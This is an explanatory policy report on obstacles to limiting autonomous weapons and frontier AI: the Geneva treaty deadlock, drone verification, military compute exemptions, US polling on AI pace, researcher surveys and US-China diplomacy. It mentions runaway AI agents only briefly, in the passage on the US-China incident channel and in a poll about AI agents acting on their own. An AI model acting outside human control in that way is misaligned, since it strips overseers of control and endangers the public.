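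The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google made it under pressure from employees, but once rivals were selling to the military and Google's leaders had changed their minds, nothing outside the company held it to the pledge. Some employees still object. In March 2026, a group of Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

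### Why one country can block a treaty

Because each contract binds only one supplier, campaigners want governments to limit autonomous weapons by treaty. Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and governments could add one on autonomous weapons.

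All 128 members must agree to any such step, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), so a single objection can block a treaty. The rule exists because a weapons treaty does little if the countries with the weapons stay out. But it also lets those countries keep talks going for years without accepting anything.

In 2018 a clear majority of members at the talks on autonomous weapons wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States refused, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for another failure to start negotiations. The 2021 conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022, if funding allowed.

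The convention's latest review conference opened on 16 November 2026. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead.

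A group of government experts now has two years to develop some kind of written agreement. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Members have therefore agreed to work on a text but have not agreed that it will be binding.

### Who wants what

About 100 countries, including some with recent experience of drone warfare, want binding rules. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, puts Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

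The United States opposes binding rules. It has long argued that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that autonomy could make some attacks more precise. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Russia also thinks existing law is enough, and in 2026 it did more than other opponents to obstruct the talks. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

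China has taken a position between the two camps. In 2021 it was one of 40 states calling for new law, but it wanted the law to cover only the use of autonomous weapons, which would let it continue to develop and stockpile them. In 2018 it had proposed a narrow definition of the weapons to ban, which excluded any weapon that people could still switch off after launch. A treaty on those terms would leave out most of the machines that armies are likely to buy.

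The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that directly target people. Countries could keep other autonomous weapons under restrictions. The ICRC argues that attackers already have a duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, which is difficult when nobody knows what the weapon will strike.

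Supporters of a treaty called the November result disappointing, but it went further than the 2018 and 2021 decisions because the experts now have to draft something. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. But the United States or Russia can block one in 2028, and weapons may change a great deal by then.

### A treaty without the military powers

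Before the conference, Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Supporters of a treaty can avoid the rule by negotiating elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

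A separate treaty could have stricter terms because its supporters would not need Russia's agreement, but it would not bind Russia. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European members began to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still discourage companies in member countries from making them and put some pressure on countries that have not joined. It would have the least effect where an army believes it needs these weapons to survive.

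The deadlock in Geneva doesn't directly prevent limits on frontier AI, because the convention covers weapons and governments can discuss training limits elsewhere under different voting rules. But any serious limit on frontier training would also need the United States to take part, and its resistance to binding rules in Geneva is a bad sign for talks on training limits.

### What an inspector can see

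Even governments that wanted to honor a treaty would struggle to verify compliance. For example, a drone might find vehicles, show them to an operator and wait for approval before attacking. A programmer could make it attack without human approval by replacing "wait for approval" with "approve after half a second", and the drone would look the same from the outside.

An inspector who asked for the software would find that line if the owner supplied the right version. But the owner could load another version minutes after the inspector left. Reading the software could also reveal how the drone recognises targets or resists jamming, which would help an enemy.

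Testing the drone has similar problems. Inspectors could cut its radio link over a practice range and see whether it still picks a target. This might catch a careless cheater, but even an honest owner could prove only that the software installed that day behaved correctly.

Several partial checks could help. A manufacturer could build a lock into the hardware so that the explosives arm only after a coded message from an operator. A drone could also reject software without an approved digital signature, and inspectors could compare the software's hash with that of a registered version. These measures work best on expensive weapons made in a few factories. Soldiers who assemble small drones from commercial parts could leave the lock out.

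In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks instead. The weapon would store its sensor data and the operator's command in a sealed record, and the army would give an international body a hash of each record. The hash would reveal nothing about the attack but expose any later change to the record. If investigators questioned a strike, the army could open the record and prove that a person had ordered the strike.

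Suppose an army registered 10,000 strikes and 2% lacked a human order. Investigators who examined 100 random records would have an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. The army could avoid detection by never registering its illegal strikes, so investigators would also need to compare the records with wreckage and witness reports. Even an accurate record can't show whether the operator thought about the target or pressed a button every two seconds.

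War can expose some violations, because drones crash and enemies examine them, as Ukraine did with the Russian V2U. But this evidence comes only after an army has used the weapon, and the side that captured it may exaggerate what it found. Countries could agree to a treaty without reliable inspections, as they did when they banned blinding lasers, but those that feared surprise attacks by autonomous weapons would have more reason to demand proof of compliance.

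### Why armed forces might accept some limits

Armies interested in autonomous weapons still have their own reasons to avoid ones they can't control, which could hit friendly forces, attack the wrong village or start a battle nobody ordered. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence systems misidentified a British jet and an American jet as missiles, and their crews shot both down, killing three airmen.

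Directive 3000.09 reflects this interest, which explains why the Pentagon can support testing while opposing a treaty. But a commander's idea of reliability may differ from the ICRC's. An army could consider a drone that hits vehicles 95% of the time a great success even if it cannot tell an ambulance from a lorry. The demand for reliability tends to weaken in an emergency, when an imperfect weapon today may look better than a tested one next year.

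Armed forces have accepted bans on weapons such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers, though usually when they had other ways to do the same job. This suggests that narrow limits have better prospects than a ban on all autonomous weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to a narrow limit on military AI, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, neither government gave up anything it clearly wanted, and neither can check the other's promise.

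A ban on drones that hunt people might fall somewhere in between. Armies could keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones and still attack tanks. But they would be tempted to automate attacks on infantry too, because of jamming, and they could usually adapt a drone that recognises lorries to recognise soldiers.

### Limits on weapons and limits on AI

People who want to slow frontier AI could avoid much of this argument, because a cap on frontier training would leave most drones untouched. Inspectors would visit data centres rather than drone workshops. The obstacles therefore differ in importance depending on the limit:

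| Obstacle | Effect on limits for autonomous weapons | Effect on limits for AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Military exemptions | Large, because they leave out the main users | Small so far, but large if a training cap exempted government data centres |
| Pressure on suppliers | Weakens each company's own restrictions | Mostly about use so far, though it could discourage pauses |
| Consensus rule in Geneva | Can block any new protocol | None directly |
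| Hidden software | Makes reliable inspection very difficult | Smaller for large data centres, except secret ones |

Armies want frontier models for intelligence and cyberattacks, so they could oppose a training cap or ask for an exemption. One exempt programme could be enough to defeat the cap. If the Pentagon got the $46 billion it has requested for government-owned AI infrastructure and spent half of it on H100 chips at the 2025 price, it would have about 740,000 of them. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty in 22 minutes and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 16 days.

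A narrower exemption would do less damage. Governments could let their armed forces run existing models on secret data but forbid them to train new ones above the cap. Inspectors would still need a way to tell the two apart inside classified buildings, where governments fear spying most. Governments could instead keep military work in separate data centres with too little computing power for a large training run. Inspectors could then check the size of these centres without seeing what the chips were doing.

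## What voters, researchers and governments say they would accept

Elected governments would find it easier to limit AI, despite pressure from companies and armed forces, if voters wanted them to. In the United States, most voters seem to want at least a slower pace. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said after the November midterms that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He also said that four in five want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He didn't name the polls, but several pollsters got similar results in 2026.

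### How many people think AI is moving too fast

In February, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% in a March online survey of 6,594 people, and the polling company YouGov (2026) found 71% among 1,549 adult citizens in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the AP-NORC Center, a polling group at the University of Chicago, found 64% among 2,140 adults interviewed from 24 to 28 September.

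| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
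| AP-NORC, from Labow, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The share who said "too fast" in YouGov's polling fell six points in three weeks, probably because the later poll let people give no opinion, and about 12% did. In early May, everyone who answered had to pick a speed. Among those with an opinion, the share who said "too fast" rose slightly.

AP-NORC found far more people who think AI is developing too slowly, though still only 8%. It asked about AI development in the United States, which may have made some people think of falling behind other countries.

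*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast in 2023, and concern has probably grown since. Democrats and Republicans share this concern, although the gap between them varies by poll. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, while YouGov's late May poll found a gap of only five points. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist quoted by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds this lack of polarisation striking when the parties disagree about almost everything else.

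Polls differ on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, found in a June survey that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73% of those over 64. But AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times. Young people may worry about different things, such as finding a first job, so the result depends on what the pollster asks.

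### Safety rules, slowdowns and pauses

Wiblin's figure of four in five probably comes from a Gallup survey published in September 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. 79% of Republicans chose the rules, which matches Wiblin's "almost 80%".

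Wiblin's account of the Gallup poll leaves out data security. Someone who wanted companies to protect medical records could have chosen the same answer as someone who wanted a cap on AI training. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. The word "maintain" suggests existing rules, but the United States has no federal law that limits AI training.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, used a more specific question. It found that 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Such standards could apply only to the release of AI systems, so even this result doesn't show that 86% want research to slow.

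Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives. In the summer of 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% were in favour and 16% against. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, found 64% in favour of an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.

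When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated. The polls differ in date and wording, but many people who accept a pause when it is the only remedy offered would apparently choose something milder if they could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in mid-September, also found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely.

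AIPI found the same pattern with data centres. Support for banning them locally fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead. This is a setback for supporters of a construction moratorium, though only 6% of voters wanted data centres with no AI rules.

Some of the support for slowing AI may be support for restricting its use. Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. Model refusals and checks on users address the first worry directly, whereas a compute cap would do little about models that criminals already have.

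People also give up nothing when they answer these polls, though pollsters sometimes mention a drawback of slowing down. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. But the phrase "get it right" makes that answer sound sensible, and respondents didn't have to consider a specific delay, such as waiting another two years for a medical treatment.

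### What happens when China comes up

Voters seem to favour careful AI development even when a pollster mentions competition with China, the usual argument against slowing down. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage risks, and two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The split was almost the same in the Axios poll seven months earlier, which gave faster breakthroughs, rather than a lead over China, as the reason to hurry.

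This comparison is only suggestive, because the two polls differed in more than the mention of China. To test the effect of that mention, a pollster could ask everyone about the same slowdown but tell a random half that China would continue at full speed. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

The closest experiments are old. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about an AI arms race with China. They randomly assigned each person to see a nationalist message, a warning about arms races, an appeal to common humanity or no message, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

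On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more investment in military AI, and the messages did little to change their views. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more investment in military AI.

Competition mattered more when the subject was weapons. In two experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use such weapons to protect American troops. A government could therefore reduce public support for a weapons ban by pointing to a rival, even if the same argument did little to reduce support for slowing frontier AI. Neither experiment tested a slowdown in frontier AI, and both predate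 ChatGPT.

Many Americans want AI development restrained but also want the United States to lead it. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, and 80% wanted to keep the rules even if that slowed development. At least 59% must therefore have given both answers. CBS News also found that most people want AI slowed but want the United States to develop it faster than China.

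These wishes are compatible if the slowdown is modest, and an agreement with China might allow a larger slowdown. But in May, 51% of American voters wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and the same share of Republicans chose independence, so a treaty could divide the parties much more than domestic safety rules do.

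Concern about rivals doesn't necessarily lead to support for more military spending. In YouGov's July poll, 55% opposed raising the defence budget to $1.14 trillion and 30% supported it. Most Republicans were in favour, while Democrats were overwhelmingly against. The question was about the size of the budget, though, and some opponents might still favour cheap drones.

### Researchers and employees

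AI researchers were much more divided than the public about the pace of AI development when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed them in late 2023. All 2,778 participants had published at leading AI venues. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed, and 38% preferred faster progress.

Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were also judging the pace of AI in 2023. Someone who was content with that pace might well think AI is moving too fast now, after the acceleration and break-ins of 2026. The survey is better evidence that researchers disagreed than of what most of them want today.

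The July 2026 letter from more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies is more recent but less representative. Many signers probably own shares in their employers and could lose money in a slowdown, which makes their request for work on pacing tools more credible. But because they chose to sign, we can't infer from their number what share of employees agree. Colleagues who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

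The signatories also asked for less than a slowdown. Someone who opposes slowing AI now might still want the government to be able to do it in an emergency. Supporting work on tools for slowing AI would place little burden on the companies until somebody used them.

### Acting out a race

Researchers can also learn what people would accept by watching them in a simulated race. In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. They decide how much to spend on capabilities and safety, and can negotiate with, spy on or sabotage one another. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, whose players included people from government, industry and universities.

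Players often raced, and the races were destabilising. They also reached international agreements in many games but had trouble making them last. Theft of models and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These results fit the formal models of races, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the people who design such games have usually read the literature on those models.

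The rules of a game can largely determine its result. If the organisers give a secret project a 50% chance of success and no serious penalty for failure, players will soon learn to cheat. Players also face no real consequences if they wreck the world, while a real president has to deal with voters, advisers and generals. People who volunteer for a day-long game about AI catastrophe may take the danger more seriously than the average minister does, or they may take bolder risks because it is a game.

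The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The exercises helped the forecasters notice moves they might not have thought of alone. Such exercises can also give officials some practice before a crisis, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a real government is to choose restraint.

### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump has repeatedly refused to slow AI. In September he told reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition. NDTV reports that his administration has also tried to speed up data centre construction, including through an executive order that eases federal permits.

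Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But on 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It might make a company more careful, but it doesn't limit how much compute the company uses or how fast it improves its models.

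AIPI found that voters prefer required government review of the most capable AI models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Worries about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But the announcement set no limit on training and required no inspections, so it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

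The Chinese government reacted angrily to the American companies' calls to pace AI development. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. TechRadar reports that the government also accused the companies of using a Cold War playbook.

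This rejected Amodei's reasons, but perhaps not every possible limit. Like the Soviet Union with the Baruch Plan, China has little reason to welcome a proposal that would keep it behind. Beijing does favour international talks, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But a month later his government published a plan to spread AI through most of the Chinese economy by 2030, so it does not seem to be preparing to slow down.

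### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. When the new Congress meets in January, the party can decide which bills reach a vote and which executives have to testify.

Democrats can't pass most laws alone, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a bill by preventing a vote on it. If all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, they would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks they could probably get those votes, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy already want to act on AI.

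Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 of the 44 Republican senators and 40 of the 185 House Republicans would have to join them and openly defy a president of their own party. Wiblin expects this to be very hard unless Congress weakens the rules until they do little.

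He sees several ways for Congress to act without winning that fight. Some measures, such as whistleblower protections and stronger export controls, may be popular enough to survive a veto. Congress can attach others to the annual defence bill or government funding bills, which a president is reluctant to veto. The Senate can also reject nominees for jobs that involve AI, and both chambers can question company staff under oath about training runs and unpublished safety tests.

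Most of these steps would provide information or restrict use, and few would slow AI development. One possible exception is a law to stop China from stealing American models. Wiblin suggests that it could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. That would amount to a pause with a clear condition for ending it, and members of Congress who reject a pause justified by safety might vote for this one as a defence against China.

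States could also regulate AI. AIPI found that only 16% of voters would bar them from doing so, and Wiblin wants California to regulate it until Congress does. A state law could apply to any company that does business in the state, but a state can't negotiate limits with China.

### Why support has not produced a limit

The gap between public opinion and the law exists partly because of the veto and partly because opinion on AI has not yet decided many elections. Wiblin, who badly wants Congress to act, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans. A voter can think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate based on petrol prices. A company that depends entirely on the next model will usually care more about an AI bill than that voter will.

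Many voters also distrust the government and the companies that would have to carry out a slowdown. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% said the same of companies' ability to develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A voter who wants slower development may still oppose giving a federal agency the power to inspect every large data centre.

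Voters who agree that AI should be slowed also favour very different measures. For example, 70% of voters might want AI slowed, with 25% preferring a compute cap, 25% safety tests and 20% a halt to data centres. No single measure would have majority support unless people also accepted their second choice. The AIPI result on data centres suggests that many would, at least when the second choice is a set of standards.

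The polls are good evidence that a politician could support stricter AI rules without offending most voters, but much weaker evidence that voters would keep supporting a costly limit after their electricity company, employer or army complained about it.

An accident could change this faster than ordinary campaigning. Wiblin believes the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that overcoming the veto will take another event at least as shocking. Legislators, many of them new to the subject, would then be working quickly, and he expects a simple demand such as "ban superintelligence" to beat technical proposals. He therefore wants specialists to draft good laws now.
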